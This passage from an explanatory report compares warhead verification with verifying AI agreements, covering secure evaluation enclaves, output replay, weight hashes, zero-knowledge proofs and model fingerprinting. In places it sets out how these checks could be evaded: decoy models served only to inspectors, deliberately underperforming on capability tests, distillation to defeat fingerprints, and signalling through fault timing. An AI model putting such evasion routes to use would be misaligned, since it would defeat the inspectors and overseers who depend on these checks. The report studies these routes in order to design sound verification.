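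Software raises the same problem. The UK–Norway team wrote one version of its software in Ada and the other in assembly language. Ada is fairly easy to read, but a complicated program called a compiler has to turn it into the binary code that runs on the chip, so an inspector who approves the Ada text also has to trust the compiler. Assembly language corresponds closely to the binary code, and the program that converts it is much simpler, but the text is longer and harder to follow. Both versions did the same mathematics, so the experiment compared only how easily they could be authenticated. The two governments' 2015 working paper describes the experiment but doesn't report which version was easier to authenticate.

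### A processor too old to have been sabotaged

Designers of information barriers have praised simplicity for decades without achieving much of it. Kütt and Glaser compared the processors in earlier prototypes with the one in their own device, IBX II:

| Device | Method | Processor | Clock speed | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET (from the late 1980s) | Attributes | Intel 186 and a programmable chip | 6–25 MHz | Custom |
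| TRIS | Template | 586 | Not listed | ROM-DOS |
| Next Generation TRIS | Template | AMD 586 and a programmable chip | 133 MHz | ROM-DOS |
| UK–Norway | Attributes | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz | Custom |
| IBX (2015) | Template | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II (2019) | Template | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe built-in software |

The first IBX, which the same Princeton group had built to be simple and open, has the fastest processor. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes the device as a cheap platform on which different teams could compare their methods, and says it was not meant for classified items. Its designers used few parts, but the processor and circuit board were proprietary.

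For IBX II, Kütt and Glaser used the 6502, a 1970s processor that powered early home computers and arcade games. They argue that its 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor, leave very little room to hide anything. They also argue that its makers could hardly have built in a weakness to exploit in arms inspections, because the chip dates from long before anyone planned to use it in one. Enthusiasts have since photographed the chip, reconstructed its full circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser suggest that no other microprocessor may be better understood at the transistor level.

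The prototype is an Apple IIe with two extra circuit boards, one to power a sodium iodide detector and one to turn the detector's pulses into numbers. It records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them into 12 energy bands and compares them with a template. The comparison uses a chi-square test like the one in TRIS, but adds up the scores for the bands instead of averaging them. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes. The team used two cobalt-60 sources as the reference item and added a weak caesium-137 source to imitate a false item. In 150 measurements of each arrangement, the two sets of scores were clearly distinct, and the threshold of 100 chosen for the demonstration separated them. At the count rate expected from a warhead one metre away, a measurement would take two to three minutes.

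This shows that a 1 MHz processor can do the work, which was the main doubt about using one. It is weaker evidence that both sides could trust the device. The extra circuit boards and the high-voltage supply on one of them are new, although the team says simpler parts could replace the supply. A host could put a modern chip in an old-looking package, so inspectors would need to confirm that each 6502 was genuine. Kütt and Glaser planned to study X-ray microscopy as a way to do this. The test version could also save complete spectra on a floppy disk, a function that a host would want removed before the device came near a warhead. Confirming that the processor is genuine also would not reveal a radioactive source that the host had hidden behind the wall.

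*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a barrier that uses no digital chips for its sensitive step. The paper argues that nobody can currently inspect the whole of a modern digital chip physically, because its features are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. In the barrier's measurement, a pulse of neutrons passes through the item, and their arrival times indicate their energies, because slower neutrons arrive later. Analogue circuits measure only selected ranges of arrival times. In tests, the barrier distinguished depleted uranium from highly enriched uranium with high confidence without revealing other information about isotopes, though the test objects had much simpler shapes than warhead components.

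None of these approaches has produced a device that rival governments accept. Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that thirty years of work had yielded no viable system, and attributed this to a lack of trust in the electronics. At the British and Norwegian workshop in 2011, delegates widely agreed that jointly trusted equipment still needed major development. No government has yet really had to decide whether to accept such a device. According to the 2026 paper on neutron beams, no state has tried to verify another's dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement.

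### What a pass or fail gives away

Even a perfect device leaks a little information, because a pass or fail verdict reveals up to one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. That is harmless if the parties agree on the question in advance. But if the inspector can choose a new question after each answer, they can learn more with each verdict.

An inspector who can repeat the test with different thresholds can work out a pit's mass almost exactly, even if the device shows only a red or green light. For example, if the inspector believes the pit contains between 2 and 6 kilograms of plutonium, the first threshold would be 4 kilograms. If the pit passes, the next threshold is 5, and if it fails, the next is 3. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten tests narrow it by a factor of 1,024, from 4 kilograms to less than 4 grams.

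The remedy is to set the thresholds in the treaty and limit the number of measurements. With a fixed threshold, each verdict usually reveals much less than one bit. If everyone is already 99 percent sure that an item will pass, the verdict reveals only about 0.08 bits on average.

The limit on repeated measurements matters even when the threshold is fixed. Radiation counts vary randomly, so an item close to the threshold will sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Suppose the threshold is 2 kilograms, the device's random error is 0.1 kilograms, and the item passes 84 times out of 100. The inspector can work out that it contains about 2.1 kilograms, give or take 15 grams or so. A host can prevent this by allowing one measurement per item, with a retest only under agreed conditions.

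Authentication makes the problem worse for devices that hold a template. An inspector would like to try many test objects to see whether the device rejects the wrong ones. But every answer also indicates how close the object is to the secret template, and a series of objects that differ in one respect at a time would reveal what the device accepts. A host could insist that inspectors test the device with an unclassified template before the host loads the secret one. The inspector then has to trust that nothing else changed during loading.

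*Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) studies a statistical version of this problem, in which a verifier holds a private sample of data and checks claims made by someone untrustworthy. The decision to accept or reject can reveal something about the sample, even if the verifier sends no other message. Differential privacy limits such leaks by making the result partly random, so that no single record changes it much. An arms inspector would be unlikely to welcome a deliberately randomized device, since each false alarm might start a diplomatic dispute.

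Verdicts can also reveal more when combined with other information. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control can teach those who would limit AI, Daley (2026) points out that a series of summary reports on computer use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. An adversary could combine the reports with satellite images, power consumption and hiring records, and could store them until better analysis tools became available. Daley proposes a requirement called filterability, under which the answer about compliance should be separable from everything else and the inspected side should be able to check what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. As evidence that progress is possible, Daley cites a method for measuring and reducing disclosure in six limited verification tasks, but cautions that the method does not establish filterability for a whole inspection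 regime that faces a hostile state.

Stealing model weights through verdicts would be very slow. A model with 100 billion weights of 8 bits each contains 800 billion bits. At one bit per verdict and a million verdicts a day, copying it would take almost 2,200 years. But 128 well-chosen questions could reveal a 128-bit encryption key, and a single answer could reveal whether a developer had trained on a particular set of documents. These examples are invented, but they suggest that a host should consider which questions an inspector may ask as carefully as how many bits leave.

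### Trusting a chip

A secure evaluation environment is an isolated computing facility that examines secret files and releases only an agreed verdict. It does for files what an information barrier does for radiation, and it needs certification and authentication for the same reasons. Three ways of providing them are under development:

| Approach | What each side has to trust | Progress by late 2026 |
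|---|---|---|
| A trusted chip | The same manufacturer and the same chip | Outside evaluators have used one on a commercial model |
| Separate processors that check each other | Its own processor, plus optical parts that both sides can inspect | A proposal, although some components exist |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics, and its own software | Researchers have run them on language models, at high cost |

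The first approach relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps data encrypted so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. Before anyone sends it a secret, the chip produces an attestation, which is a hash of the software it has loaded, signed with a key that the manufacturer built in. Someone far away can check the attestation to confirm that the chip is running the program both sides approved.

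Google and several partners tried this in an evaluation announced on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the aim was to avoid the usual choice between showing the developer the test questions, which it could then train on, and giving the outside evaluator the model's weights. In the pilot, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content.

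The partners put the weights and the questions in a protected environment on NVIDIA H100 processors in Google's cloud. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), notes that such hardware does not provide two-way secrecy by itself, so the partners had to build a procedure on top of the two basic guarantees it offers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the organisation's software was used to submit, approve and run each side's code. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both parties approved the code through attestation before the encrypted weights and questions went in, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers from its run. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, in 2024, had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

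The pilot showed that two organisations can use such an environment to protect real secrets while testing a commercial model, but an inspection between rivals would be harder. The evaluators received the model's answers, which contain far more information than a pass or fail. Both sides had to trust NVIDIA's hardware, and the evaluators also relied on a service run by the company they were testing. That may be reasonable for partners with contracts and reputations to protect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judged such methods nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but warned that existing hardware might not be secure enough for verification between states.

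Cankaya is more pessimistic, arguing that a state is unlikely to believe that a commercial manufacturer can resist a foreign intelligence service or would refuse its own government. Nuclear researchers, Cankaya argues, spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips. Cankaya concludes that AI researchers should put little effort into repeating the attempt with processors millions of times more complex.

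### A processor for each side

Cankaya's alternative gives up on a shared device. The host and the inspector each supply a computer that they trust, and a third party supplies another. All three stand inside the host's data centre, each isolated from the outside, and process the same secret files. Cankaya wrote the design to check what AI computers have been doing, using hashes that a separate recording system sends to the inspector. A check would go as follows:

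1. The inspector picks some of the hashes at random and sends the request in over a one-way optical link. The transmitter has a laser and no receiver, and the host watches the link for any signal going the other way.
2. The host supplies the files behind those hashes. Optical splitters give each computer an identical copy.
3. Each computer checks the files against the hashes, repeats the recorded computation and applies the agreed test.
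4. The computers compare their verdicts. If the verdicts differ, none leaves the environment.
5. An agreed verdict goes out through the host's equipment, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back again and can send it at a random time. This removes any message hidden in the light or the timing. Another splitter returns a copy to the inspector's computer, so that it can detect any change the host has made.

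Certification and authentication no longer depend on the same machine. The host does not have to trust the inspector's computer, because the host's own computer checks every output against the expected result before it leaves. The inspector does not have to trust the host's computer either, because that computer cannot produce a favourable verdict alone. If the host programmed it to approve everything, the two computers would disagree, and the inspector would have no verdict and a reason to investigate. A doctored information barrier would instead show the inspector a green light and raise no suspicion.

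Both sides still have to trust the parts that direct the light. The simplest splitter is made of fused glass fibres, which an inspector can check under a microscope. Cankaya suggests making these parts easy to replace, so that either side could demand one at a moment's notice and take it to a laboratory. This is random selection again, but the part being checked is a piece of glass, which is much simpler than a chip with billions of transistors.

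The method also needs the computers to agree exactly, which is difficult because computers round numbers as they go, so the order of additions can change the result. Working to three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. AI processors do billions of such additions in parallel. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that a verifier can still reproduce a model's output down to the last bit if it knows certain factors. Cankaya lists these as the type of processor, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among processors, and the number of requests handled together. Only the last changes while a model is running, so the host would have to record it.

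The sides may not have trustworthy processors fast enough to run a large model. Cankaya proposes pairing a small, carefully verified controller with an ordinary AI processor that nobody trusts. The controller gives the processor the inputs but withholds the host's claimed result, so a sabotaged processor could not simply copy it. The controller then compares the processor's output with the claimed result.

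A warhead inspection could not easily copy this arrangement. Every computer can read the same digital file identically, but two sets of electronics would measure a detector's weak electrical pulses slightly differently. The sides could split the signal after converting it to numbers, but both would then have to trust the detector and the converter. This comparison is an inference that Cankaya does not make, but it suggests that the approach suits weights better than warheads.

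### Weak points in the cross-check

The three computers protect each other only if they do not share a flaw. A bug in a shared software library, or components from the same factory, could let one attack defeat them all. Cankaya therefore calls for separate supply chains and little shared code. Separate supply chains are hard to arrange for machines that run large AI models, because few companies make suitable processors.

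The inspector's computer also handles the host's secrets in readable form, so the host has to block every other route by which they could leak, including radio signals, sound and the power supply. Cankaya considers even a few leaked bits potentially serious here. The environment might fill only three server racks, which makes it easier to guard than a data centre. But the inspector presumably cannot take the computer home for examination after it has processed another state's secret weights, and until then it stands in the host's building. This again raises the problem of who last held the device, for which Cankaya relies on cameras, guards and random inspections.

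Disagreements can also leak a little information. A dishonest inspector could program a computer to give a wrong verdict whenever it found a certain secret in the files. The comparison would then fail, and the inspector could infer from the missing verdict that the files contained the secret. Cankaya counts each fault as leaking one bit and proposes an agreed limit on faults. The limit would have to be strict, because the timing of faults can also carry information. With three faults allowed in 1,000 checks, a computer that could choose which checks to spoil would have about 167 million possible patterns, enough to send roughly 27 bits. Wiping its memory between checks would make this harder.

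Nobody has built the system. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and leaves open how to install and power the computers securely, how many leaked bits are acceptable, and where exactly the inspector's end of the link should be. Some of the parts have precedents. TrustGuard, an American research project, tested a small chip that checks a larger processor's work before letting any output leave, and described the prototype in about 3,500 lines of hardware code. That design depends on everyone trusting the small chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a demonstration version of the recording system would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. A prototype would be an early step, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) lists research problems that need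 significant progress before states could verify such rules with confidence.

### Proof without a shared machine

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for an evaluation environment. The host runs the secret computation on its own machines and produces a proof that the result is correct. The inspector checks the proof at home on a computer of its choice, so none of its equipment touches the secret. The earlier warhead experiments had to imitate this idea physically, with bubble detectors and foils, but the mathematics applies directly to computer files.

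*zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies such proofs to the training of language models. In its scheme, the host first publishes a commitment to its weights, then proves that the committed weights reach the score it claims on a public set of texts. A host that swapped the weights, changed the model's declared structure or exaggerated the score would have a negligible chance of producing a valid proof. The auditor learns nothing else about the weights.

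The obstacle is computing time. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 graphics processor to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. At that rate, a processor can produce about 108 proofs a day. That is far too slow for checking every request to a popular service, but random sampling needs far fewer proofs. Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 processors handling 17 billion requests a day. If 100 additional processors only produced proofs, and every proof was valid, the inspector could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules.

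For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya estimates that the same assurance would take 1,000 processors. The estimate assumes that the computation needed for a proof keeps growing with the square root of the model's size, as it did in zkLLM's tests on much smaller models. It also covers only requests that the host has recorded. Checking one declared model would need many fewer proofs than monitoring a whole service, so computation is less of an obstacle there.

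Another limit is that the proofs work with whole numbers, while AI processors use rounded decimals, so a proof describes only a close approximation of the computation. The effect on quality is tiny. For one model with 7 billion weights, the error score on a standard test rose from 7.036 to 7.049. But the output may not match what the model originally produced, and building a proof that reproduces every rounding step is still an open problem. Most systems also require the host to publish the model's structure, including the number and type of its layers, which a developer may consider secret. Researchers have hidden the structure of some image-recognition networks, revealing only the approximate size.

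Some checks may not allow a short proof. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) looks for quick, private ways to check an AI system's conclusions, for example when the evidence is a patient's medical record. It cites earlier results showing that quick verification has limits for computations that consult an outside source, even when privacy isn't required.

The term "zero knowledge" also covers only the proof, and a working service reveals more. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proof system for commercial AI services, is designed to leave some information visible, including the length of the model's hidden reasoning, the timing of its answers, upper limits on its size, periods when the service was down and every update to the model. Commercial services already reveal some of this to their customers. But a dated list of model updates would show a rival state how fast a developer is working,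 which is the kind of information Daley warns about.

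## How could an inspector confirm which weights a developer holds?

A commitment to a weight file could serve the same purpose as a warhead template. The host would give the inspector a hash of the file, and the inspector would later check whether a file the host presents has the same hash. Treating the hash as a template is an inference from nuclear practice, but Cankaya proposes a similar register for an agreement between rival states. Under that proposal, developers would commit to every checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during or after training) and deposit the commitments with at least one independent body without revealing the files.

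### How a hash stands in for a file

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, processes a file in 64-byte blocks. It starts from a fixed 256-bit number, mixes the first block into it with additions and bit shifts, and carries the result forward to the next block. The number left after the last block is the hash. A model with 100 billion weights of 8 bits each fills about 1.6 billion blocks. Changing any weight alters every result from the block containing it onwards, including the hash.

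The hash reveals almost nothing about such a large file. The only known way to recover the file from its hash is to guess the whole file and hash the guess, which could succeed if there were few candidates. For example, an inspector could hash every openly published model to check whether the host was using one. The host can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the file before hashing it, much as the Princeton team added arbitrary data to its punched card.

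Unlike a TRIS template, a hash does not have to stay secret, so the parties could print it in the treaty. The hashes must also match exactly, which leaves no margin of error that someone could exploit with a careful substitute. The chance that two different files share a 256-bit hash by accident is about 1 in 10^77.

A hash that the host sends over is weak evidence, because the host could copy it from an old record after replacing the file. The host would have to load the file into the secure evaluation environment, where each side's computer would hash it and the computers would release only whether the hash matched. Even then, every copy of a file has the same hash, so a match cannot show that this is the copy the inspector saw last year.

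### Nearly the same model, a different hash

A developer may keep many versions of one model. It may round the weights from 16 bits to 4 (quantization) so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, convert the file to another format, or train the model a little more to correct a fault. Each version has a different hash, even if it behaves almost identically to the original.

The cosine similarity of two sets of weights, *a* and *b*, shows how little may have changed:

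similarity = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / √(Σ *aᵢ*² × Σ *bᵢ*²)

The similarity score is 1 if the two sets of weights are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, compared a quantized copy of the open model Mistral 7B with the original and found a similarity of 0.998. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. A hash comparison could not distinguish the copy from the unrelated model, because neither hash would match the original's.

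A dishonest host could change a file's hash by adding a tiny amount to one weight. It could also reorder the units within a layer and rearrange their connections to fit, which would leave the model's behaviour unchanged apart from rounding. A list of forbidden hashes would therefore catch only a careless host. A list of permitted hashes works better, because any altered file then counts as undeclared. Cankaya considers checking a deployed model against such a list an unambiguous task. The host would have to register each version before using it, and the inspector would still have to find any files the host had not declared.

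### The first file

A host could commit to a small, outdated model and declare it to be its most capable one, and every later check would find a perfect match. Inspectors face the same initialization problem with the first warhead, and the precision of the hash does not solve it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises this difficulty for tests of a rival's model, where the evaluator has to know that the tested weights are the ones the developer uses in deployment or produced in training.

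For warheads, Vavrek and colleagues suggested choosing the reference item from a missile on active duty. A public AI service offers a comparable opportunity. A company that served its customers a poor model just to mislead an inspector would lose business, so the answers that customers receive are evidence of what the company really runs. The following procedure is an inference that combines this idea with research on replaying model outputs:

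1. The host commits to the weights, the software and any hidden instructions that the service adds to customers' questions.
2. The inspector uses the service as a customer, and records the questions, the answers and the random seeds behind them.
3. The host loads the committed files into the evaluation environment, where the computers check them against the hashes.
4. The computers replay the recorded exchanges, measure how well the committed model reproduces the answers, and release a pass or fail.

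The host has to commit to a file before it sees the recorded answers. Otherwise it could choose or train a file to fit them.

### Replaying an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and the service usually adds random noise before choosing the token with the highest total:

total = score + *T* × noise.

The temperature, *T*, controls how varied the answers are. The noise comes from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. Anyone with the same seed, weights and software can regenerate the noise and should arrive at the same token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) builds a test on this principle. The checker feeds the question and the finished answer through the model together and compares its own choice of token with the recorded one at each position. Processing the question and answer together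 is typically three to five times faster than generating the answer again.

Even when the developer is honest, rounding can still make two runs of the same model produce different text. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a large model received the same input 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and produced 80 different answers. Rounding usually changes a token only when two candidates are almost tied, but one changed token can alter the rest of the answer. An inspector can avoid this problem by checking the recorded text position by position, because each prediction then starts from the words the service produced.

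Some disagreement remains. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed 250 honest answers from each of four models:

| Model | Tokens that differed | Answers with at least one difference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% |

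An inspector who required a perfect match would reject most honest answers from three of the four models, so the test by Karvonen and colleagues measures the size of each disagreement. In an invented example, the replay gives token A a total of 14.20, token B 14.19 and token C 11.00. Rounding can easily explain the gap of 0.01 if the service returned B, but the gap of 3.20 if it returned C would be much harder to explain. The test caps extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs on trusted machines.

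### How much text the inspector needs

This test distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the original within 300 tokens, roughly a page of text. At that length, a batch from the quantized model had more than a 99.9 percent chance of scoring worse than a batch from the original. Keeping false alarms below 1 percent took more text, about 1,000 tokens for the noisiest of the three models. A subtler change, which rounded only the model's working memory to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

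These experiments changed how a model ran but did not replace it with another model. An unrelated model, or a smaller one trained to imitate the original, would presumably diverge sooner. A version of the original with a little extra training might take longer to detect, especially if the inspector's questions did not involve what the training had changed.

An honest host could also fail the test. If the service runs a 4-bit version and the host commits to the 16-bit original, the replay won't match the service's outputs. Karvonen and colleagues saw other innocent causes of divergence when they tested five companies that offered the open model Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 500,000 tokens from each company at temperature zero, which removes the random noise and the need for a seed. Two services behaved much as their advertised settings implied, but the other three diverged further. Two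 of those three used an older conversation format with older built-in instructions, which probably explained much of the gap. A replay in the evaluation environment would therefore need the service's hidden instructions as well as its weights.

The parties would also have to decide which software to accept as legitimate. For one model, switching to a different standard software package produced gaps about as large as rounding the working memory did. A tolerance wide enough to accept both packages would also make it easier for a slightly altered model to pass.

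Exact replay could remove the need for a tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* traces the truly unpredictable results in its experiments to a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. It also describes a program for ordinary processors that predicts, to the last bit, what several types of NVIDIA chip will compute. The author checked the program on a full pass through a model with 4 billion weights. With exact replay, even a close relative of the committed model should fail. But the inspector would have to rely on the host's record of how many requests the service handled together, which a customer cannot see. The host would have little reason to falsify that record, because a false entry would usually make the replay fail.

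An inspector who kept repeating a statistical test would eventually raise a false alarm by chance. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues address this with a running score that starts at 1 and changes after every answer. In an invented example, no more than 10 percent of honest answers contain a suspiciously large gap. Each answer with such a gap multiplies the score by 2.8, and every other answer multiplies it by 0.8. For an honest service, the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If 40 percent of answers had large gaps, the score would typically pass 200 after about 19 answers.

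An honest service's running score has at most a 0.5 percent chance of reaching 200, however long the checks continue. The method allows another 0.5 percent for the risk that the 10 percent limit is wrong. The team simulated 1,000 honest sequences of 250 answers for each model, and the score raised no false alarms. A rule that raised an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous wrongly flagged at least 98 percent of them. The guarantee holds only while the mix of questions, the model and the software stay the same, so the inspector would have to recalibrate after each update.

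### Which answers to replay

A host that recognised the inspector could use the committed decoy to answer the inspector's requests and the real model to answer everyone else's. Requests at temperature zero might give the inspector away, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could behave well on those alone. Ordinary requests would be safer, but the service would have to disclose how it chooses tokens and let customers set the seed.

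The inspector could instead pick answers to check from all the service's past traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, designed for developers who fear that a hacker has taken over a server and is hiding pieces of the weights in its answers. The system logs every question, answer and seed, and a separate machine replays a secret random sample. The check works only if the log is trustworthy and nobody can predict or influence the selection.

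A developer checking its own servers can keep that log itself, but in an inspection the developer is the suspect, so the record would have to come from equipment the inspector trusts, such as Cankaya's recording system. As with the sampling of stored plutonium containers, about 300 successful checks would rule out a false-record rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, provided that each check is enough on its own to show whether a record is false. Exact replay nearly meets that condition, but a statistical test may need to combine several answers.

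The service could also record a short summary of the model's internal activity alongside each answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that such summaries exposed 4-bit quantization within two tokens. However, the summaries show only that particular weights processed the text, not that those weights generated it. A host could generate the answer with one model and then run another over the finished text to produce the summary.

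A successful replay links the committed file to the public service. It cannot show that the file contains the host's most capable model, because a model used only internally produces no public outputs. Warhead types that a state keeps only in storage present the same difficulty.

Training records could help an inspector confirm which weights belong to an unreleased model. Baker's framework includes checking that a developer trained its models as it claims, for instance by rerunning parts of the declared work and comparing the total declared work with what the developer's computers could have done. Suppose a data centre provided a million chip-days of computing last year, and the host says it used most of them to train the committed model. If that model is a decoy that took only 20,000 chip-days to train, the host has to account for the other 980,000. This example is an inference from Baker's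 framework, and the check covers only the computers that the inspector knows about.

### Attributes for weights

Baker distinguishes checking whether a model and its outputs were produced as claimed from checking whether the model has a required property, such as staying within a limit on training operations or scoring below a set level on a test of dangerous abilities. These properties resemble the attributes checked in a warhead inspection, although this comparison is an inference. Checking them requires no reference model, the thresholds can be public, and a small change to the file usually doesn't change the result.

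As with plutonium, the usefulness of checking an attribute depends on which false items would pass. A developer could easily meet a minimum number of weights with a file of random numbers, or with a small model padded with layers that do nothing. The file does not show the number of training operations, so the inspector would need the training records to check it.

A minimum test score is harder to fake, because a file that can answer difficult questions is itself a capable model. The host could still submit the wrong model, such as a free one from the internet, so the parties would have to set the threshold above what the best openly available model could score and raise it as those models improved. The host could also train a small model on the test questions. Unpublished questions, like those in Google's pilot with AVERI, would guard against this.

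Scores also vary by chance. Suppose the threshold is 80 percent and a model would answer 82 percent correctly over the long run. With 1,000 randomly chosen questions, the standard deviation is about 1.2 percentage points, so the model would pass about 95 percent of the time. A host with a genuine model would probably ask for a lower threshold, which would let more substitute models pass.

If the agreement sets a maximum score, the host instead has an incentive to make the model score low. It might train the model to fail the test questions and restore its abilities afterwards. An inspector could compare the model's test answers with its answers to ordinary customers, since making those worse would hurt the host's business.

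### Recognising a related model

Similarity tests, often called model fingerprints, are less strict than a hash, which cannot identify a modified copy, and more specific than an attribute, which cannot distinguish one capable model from another. Researchers have developed them mainly to find out whether one company has copied another's model.

Bin Adil and Aamir recount such a dispute from July 2025. An anonymous group compared statistics of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and found a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. The group's analysis then disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat it. Parties to an agreement that relied on similarity would need to settle the method, the threshold and the scores of unrelated models before any dispute arose.

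The tool modelDNA checks whether one model was derived from another by comparing samples from the same positions in each model's weight file. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes. It combines cosine similarity with three other kinds of comparison and gives no firm verdict when the evidence is unclear. In a test with 15 real models and eight possible parents, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one and raised no false alarms in the other 107 pairings. The test was small, and the models' developers had openly documented the parentage, so it is weak evidence of how the tool would perform against a host that is trying to hide a connection.

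In other measurements, the results varied with the method and the type of change to the model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (October 2026) compared methods on models changed by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) or pruning (cutting out parts of the network). It reports that one measure based on the weights fell clearly for some fine-tuned models and fell nearly to zero after pruning. The paper's own method stayed close to 1 for every fine-tuned model.

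*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model's family from the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes requests the model refuses from those it answers. The method assigned all 76 modified models to the correct one of six families, and independently trained models had similarity scores close to zero when compared with each other. However, the method always chose the nearest of the six families, and an inspector would also need to know when a model belonged to none of them.

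Copies of a model can score only slightly higher on a similarity test than two different models do. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 open models the same 250 questions and listed the words that each model favoured internally. They scored each pair of models by dividing the number of words on both lists by the number on either list. Copies quantized to 4 bits scored 0.82 to 0.85 against their originals, but one pair of different models reached 0.81. Models trained separately on identical data averaged 0.48, compared with 0.39 for models fine-tuned from a shared parent. A high score may therefore reflect similar training data rather than a shared origin.

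The table shows how three tests would probably treat files that a host might present in place of the committed one. None of these files would match the hash. Most entries are inferences from how the tests work.

| File presented | Replay of recorded answers | Minimum test score | Similarity of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original rounded to 4 bits | Fails with enough text | Usually passes | High |
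| The original after light fine-tuning | Probably fails with enough text | Usually passes | Usually high |
| The original after heavy pruning | Fails | May pass | May be low |
| A new model trained to imitate the original | Fails | May pass | Low |
| An unrelated model of equal ability | Fails | Passes | Low |
| The original with a few crucial weights spoiled | Fails | Fails | High |

The last row shows why similarity alone would be poor evidence that the host had presented a working model. A host that wanted to keep its best model out of an inspection could present a copy with a small part damaged and most of the weights unchanged. The inspector would also need a minimum score or a replay.

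Like radiation templates, similarity tests need a tolerance and a secret reference. A modelDNA fingerprint contains samples of the weights, so the comparison would have to run inside the evaluation environment.

Deliberate concealment is even harder to detect. Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that have defeated fingerprints once thought robust, and they do not claim that their tool would resist a determined opponent. A host could also use distillation, in which a new model learns from an old one's answers. The new model can gain much of the old one's ability without copying its weights, so comparing the two files would reveal no connection. An inspector would have to check the training records, which should include the old model's answers.

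## Can weights be kept under watch as warhead containers are?

Once an inspector has confirmed which weights a developer holds, the inspector still has to check that they stay where they are. The US Department of Energy's *Transparency and Verification Options* (1997) examines the same problem for warheads. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin were discussing a treaty that would cover the destruction of warheads, and the department wanted to know what Russian inspectors could monitor at its Pantex and Y-12 plants. For most of its analysis, the study group assumed that the items arriving at the plants were genuine warheads, although it had found this hard to confirm.

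### Ten activities and four options

The group listed ten things that could happen during monitoring:

1. The host declares its schedule, its warheads and the components it recovers.
2. Inspectors make spot checks in the storage areas.
3. Cameras and other sensors watch the storage areas between visits.
4. Inspectors follow warheads from storage to the gate of the dismantlement area.
5. They check everything that enters or leaves a fenced-off part of that area.
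6. They follow warheads and components inside the area.
7. They search the disassembly rooms before and after use.
8. They watch the disassembly, in person or by camera.
9. They follow the nuclear components back to storage.
10. They monitor what happens to the other parts, such as explosives and electronics.

The group combined these into four options, all with the declarations, the storage checks and custody up to the gate. Option 1 adds nothing inside the gate, so a host that had hidden old pits there could send them out and keep the warhead intact. Option 2 adds the guarded fence. Option 3 has no fence, but inspectors follow each warhead to the disassembly room and search the room before and after disassembly. In option 4, inspectors watch the disassembly itself, so they don't need to search the room.

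Where the table gives two ratings, the first applies if inspectors learn only confidential facts, such as when warheads move. The second applies if the two countries exchange weapon design information.

| Option | Confidence in dismantlement | Risk of exposing other secrets | Disruption to the plant | Cost up to the first inspection | Later cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Storage and gate | Low / moderate | Low / low to moderate | Low | $2.5 million | $0.12 million per inspection |
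| 2. Guarded fence | Moderate / high | Low to moderate / moderate | Moderate | $12 million | $5.5 million a year |
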